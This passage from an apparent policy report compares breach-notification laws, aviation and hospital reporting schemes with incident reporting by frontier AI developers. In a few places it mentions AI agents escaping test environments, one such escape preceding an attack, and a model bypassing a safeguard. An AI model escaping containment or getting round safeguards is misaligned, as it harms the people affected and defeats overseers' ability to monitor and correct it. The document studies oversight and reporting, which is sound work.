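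Legal protection may be necessary for sharing, but it was not enough to keep members in this programme. Many companies left even though the 2015 Act's safe harbour covered those that shared information throughout these years. The auditors blamed the decline partly on CISA's lack of a strategy for recruiting and keeping contributors, according to The Record's *CISA pledges to resolve threat sharing program issues*.

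Frontier developers would probably find it harder to share what governments want from them, because someone has to interpret a test of a model's hacking skill, while a computer can send a server's address automatically. Dependence on one contributor would also be a more serious problem. If the developer with the most capable model left a group of six, officials could lose the information they most needed, even if the other five stayed.

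### What breach-notification laws achieved

Between 2003 and 2018, every US state passed a law requiring companies to notify people whose personal data had been stolen. Because the states acted in different years, researchers can compare states that had a law with states that didn't yet have one.

Romanosky and colleagues used identity-theft complaints to the Federal Trade Commission from 2002 to 2009, with one observation for each state in each half-year (800 in total). They compared each state with itself before and after its data breach disclosure law, while allowing for changes that affected the whole country. In a draft, they estimated that the laws reduced identity theft caused by data breaches by 5.7%, and in the version published in 2011 their estimate was 6.1%. But Romanosky (2010) acknowledged in *Evaluating data breach disclosure laws* that an earlier analysis that stopped in 2006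 had found no statistically significant effect.

The main weakness is that the commission counts complaints, and many victims never complain. A letter about a breach might also prompt some people to check their accounts and complain, which would hide part of any fall in identity theft. The laws could do little about identity theft that began with stolen post or a lost wallet. In one phone survey that the paper cites, only 12% of victims traced the theft to their dealings with a company, while 56% didn't know the cause.

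Kesari (2024), in *Do Data Breach Notification Laws Work?*, used about 20 years of the same kind of data to study each legal provision separately. Kesari compared each state that adopted a provision with a weighted average of states without it, choosing the weights so that the average complaint rate closely matched the adopting state's before the change. The estimated effect is the difference between the two rates after the change.

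| Provision | Estimated change in identity-theft reports |
|---|---|
| Companies must notify the people affected | −5.6% |
| They must also notify a state regulator | −9.6% |
| They must also notify credit-reporting agencies | −7.7% |
| The law sets a fixed deadline | −9.3% |
| The law covers encrypted data stolen along with its key | −11.5% |
| Victims can sue | −3.4% |
| Companies must disclose even breaches they consider low-risk | +4.9% |

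The result for reporting to regulators is the most relevant to AI, because frontier developers' incident reports go to officials. But companies in those states also had to tell the public, so the estimate doesn't show what a confidential report would achieve on its own. Kesari also can't tell whether regulators helped victims, frightened companies into improving their security, or both.

The largest estimated fall came from closing a loophole for encrypted data. Many states had exempted such data without addressing cases where thieves also took the key, so a company did not have to report the theft of data that the thieves could read. The AI laws of California, New York and Illinois have a comparable gap, because a developer does not have to report stolen model weights until somebody is hurt.

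The increase in the last row is weak support for the Frontier Model Forum's warning that broad reporting rules make important cases hard to find. The notices went to consumers, who may start ignoring letters if they get too many, whereas a reporting office can hire people to sort reports. More notices may also have led people to report identity theft they would otherwise have missed, although Kesari found little evidence for this.

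All these estimates have limits. Researchers have only a few years of data from before the early laws, and the overall match between the twins and the real states was weakest for the deadline provision. Companies that operate nationally may also have followed the strictest state's rules everywhere, which would make later laws look less effective than they were.

*Do US State Breach Notification Laws Decrease Firm Data Breaches?* (Greenwood and Vaaler, 2023) compared states before and after their laws and found no decrease in the number or size of breaches. The laws bring more breaches to light, which may partly explain this result. The result could also be consistent with a fall in identity theft, because people who learn about a breach can freeze their credit before a thief uses their data.

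Penalties may matter more than notices. *Fool Me Twice?* (2019) examined companies that had suffered breaches between 2005 and 2016, and found that policies raising the cost of a breach reduced a company's later breaches by up to 50%, depending on the policy. If the finding applies to AI, it suggests that the state laws may have limited effect, because their fines are small for a large developer.

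Public disclosure has worked in other fields by letting customers and investors react. Romanosky and colleagues cite research in which displaying restaurants' hygiene grades raised inspection scores and reduced food poisoning. In another study, the companies whose shares fell most after they disclosed toxic emissions later cut their emissions the most. Confidential AI incident reports can't work this way because customers and investors don't see them, so only officials can act on them.

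### What aviation, railways and hospitals suggest

Wei and Heim compared reporting systems in nine US industries: nuclear power, aviation, pesticides, pharmaceuticals, cybersecurity, dams, rail, workplace safety and healthcare. They describe each system by seven features. These features also show the differences between ONCD's questionnaire, California's incident reports and the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), the best-known voluntary scheme.

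| Feature | ONCD's April questions | California's incident reports | Aviation's ASRS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy goal | Learning | Learning and accountability | Learning |
| Who reports, and to whom | Technology companies to a White House office | Frontier developers to an emergency office | Aviation workers to NASA, the space agency |
| Type of incident | Security, but no incident needed | Safety and security | Safety |
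| How far the risk has developed | General practices and known flaws | Mostly actual harm | Hazards and near misses |
| Enforcement | Voluntary | Mandatory, with fines for large developers | Voluntary |
| Anonymity | No public terms | Confidential | NASA removes names |
| What happens afterwards | Nothing published | State review and an annual report | Regular feedback on hazards |

It is hard for one system to both collect voluntary reports and enforce rules, because people who expect punishment won't volunteer their mistakes. Aviation therefore gives these jobs to different organisations. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) regulates airlines and pilots, while NASA runs the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) and can't punish anyone. With some exceptions, the FAA can't use ASRS reports in enforcement. The FAA also involved the industry early in the system's design.

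ASRS has operated since 1975. According to Wei and Heim, it regularly produces feedback on hazards and has uncovered information that no other source provided. These results are good evidence for the first two effects, more and better information. They don't prove that the scheme prevented accidents, because aircraft, training and air traffic control also improved over the same period.

The Federal Railroad Administration set up a similar confidential scheme for near misses, also run by NASA, but only 23 of about 800 US railway companies took part, and some later withdrew because they thought it was ineffective. A neutral operator and a promise of confidentiality were therefore not enough to attract most companies. One difference may be that pilots can report to ASRS on their own, whereas the railway scheme depended on companies signing up.

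A reporting system that covers only serious harm can miss most incidents. In one hospital study that Wei and Heim cite, fewer than 1% of reported safety incidents caused major harm, 18% caused minor or temporary harm, and 82% caused none. If AI incidents followed the same pattern, a law limited to major harm would capture fewer than one in a hundred. They may not, but in the OpenAI case an unreported escape in May preceded an attack in July.

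Fear of lawsuits affects reporting in hospitals too. In one survey, 72% of doctors said they would be more likely to report incidents if opponents in court couldn't obtain the reports. But the fall in membership of the federal cyber programme suggests that people may not do what they say they would.

Dixon and Frase (2024), in *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*, compared incident reporting in healthcare, transport and cybersecurity. They found that because healthcare relied on voluntary reports, incidents went unreported and analysts couldn't compare the data. Transport had a more established system, including boards that investigate the causes of accidents. In cybersecurity, the US government had been moving from voluntary standards to mandatory reports. Dixon and Frase recommend combining mandatory reports, voluntary reports and reports from the public, with a standard set of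 information for all three.

Many industries already combine mandatory, voluntary and public reports because each kind catches different events. A duty to report works best for serious harm, which is rare, fairly easy to define and tempting to conceal. For instance, device manufacturers submit an estimated 90% of the reports in the Food and Drug Administration's main database because the law requires them to. Near misses are far more common and harder to define, and the only witness may be the person who made the mistake. Reports from the public can expose cases that companies have missed or concealed.

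A mandatory rule can also fail if it is vague. The US auto regulator required car makers to hand over documents about safety defects but didn't make clear which documents it meant. According to Wei and Heim, manufacturers answered its questions in confusing language and denied that the defects were related to safety. One later recalled cars for those same defects. California's requirement that an event show "materially increased" catastrophic risk leaves developers similar room to argue.

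Both comparisons give better evidence about how reporting systems work than about how well they work. Wei and Heim chose industries that already had robust reporting, so their cases include few outright failures. They did not weigh costs against benefits. They also focused on safety incidents, while many of the governments' questions since April have been about security.

### How well do the lessons carry over to AI?

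The small number of frontier developers hurts some of these schemes and helps others. NASA can protect a pilot by removing the name from a report, because thousands of people could have written it. Removing a frontier developer's name wouldn't hide its identity, but each developer has many engineers, so an AI version of ASRS could take reports from individuals and conceal who wrote them. Trade unions help run some of the FAA's other voluntary schemes, but AI companies have almost no unions, so engineers would have less protection if an employer objected.

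Having few companies makes mandatory reporting easier. Officials could agree a form with six developers much faster than with 800 railways, and could phone any company that missed a deadline. But each refusal matters more. If Meta and xAI don't answer a questionnaire, as happened in the OECD's first round, the responses leave out a large part of the industry.

Secrecy is a more serious obstacle. One study estimated that 91% of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft reached the FAA's reporting systems, and air traffic staff and other sources often confirmed or added to the main reports. But when an AI agent leaves its test environment without damaging anything, the only record may be in its developer's logs. Nobody else can then report the escape or work out how many similar ones the developer left out.

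A model's capabilities are even harder to report than incidents, because there may be no event to trigger a report. The closest comparison is with industries such as nuclear power, where some reporting systems cover hazards as well as incidents. But engineers at a plant usually know what makes a valve safe, whereas AI developers still disagree about how much hacking skill is dangerous.

The speed of technological change affects how long a report stays useful. Airlines fly the same type of aircraft for decades, so a fault that a pilot reports this year may prevent an accident ten years from now. An AI developer may replace a model within months. A report about how one model bypassed a particular safeguard could soon be out of date, but a report that nobody was monitoring the test logs would stay useful much longer.

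Evaluating a reporting law can take years. Romanosky and colleagues needed data up to 2009 to find a clear effect from laws that began in 2003. If evaluating California's AI law also took six years, the results would arrive in 2032 and describe companies and models that had since changed greatly.

### What nobody can infer without a comparison group

To measure a rule's effect, researchers need to estimate what would have happened without it. The breach studies could do this because the laws took effect at different times and each state had its own count of identity theft. The AI laws will also take effect at different times, but they cover largely the same developers, and when a developer protects a model better, people in every state are safer. No comparable group of frontier developers is outside all these rules.

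Comparing one year with the next would be unreliable because serious incidents are rare. Suppose AI models cause an average of six serious break-ins a year, at random, and a new law has no effect. The following year would still have about a 15% chance of three or fewer, which would look as if the law had at least halved the number. Models, monitoring and attackers' methods would also have changed.

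Comparing developers that volunteer information with those that don't has a different flaw, because the two groups may already differ in other ways. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum had the six highest scores on the White House commitments, averaging 74% compared with 41% for the other companies. Membership may have made them more open, but it is at least as likely that large developers with safety teams were more willing both to join and to publish.

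The closest thing to a direct test of voluntary against compelled questions came in 2026, when Representative Casar and the European Commission both asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents they had experienced. Casar got no count, and nobody outside the Commission can say whether it got a better answer. If it did, the extra three months of bad publicity might explain the difference just as well as the threat of a fine.

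Officials could estimate one effect, the share of incidents reported to the government, without a comparison group. Independent auditors would need to examine a random sample of each developer's test logs and check which incidents the company had reported. The auditors promised under the White House Accord could do this, but the published commitments do not require it.
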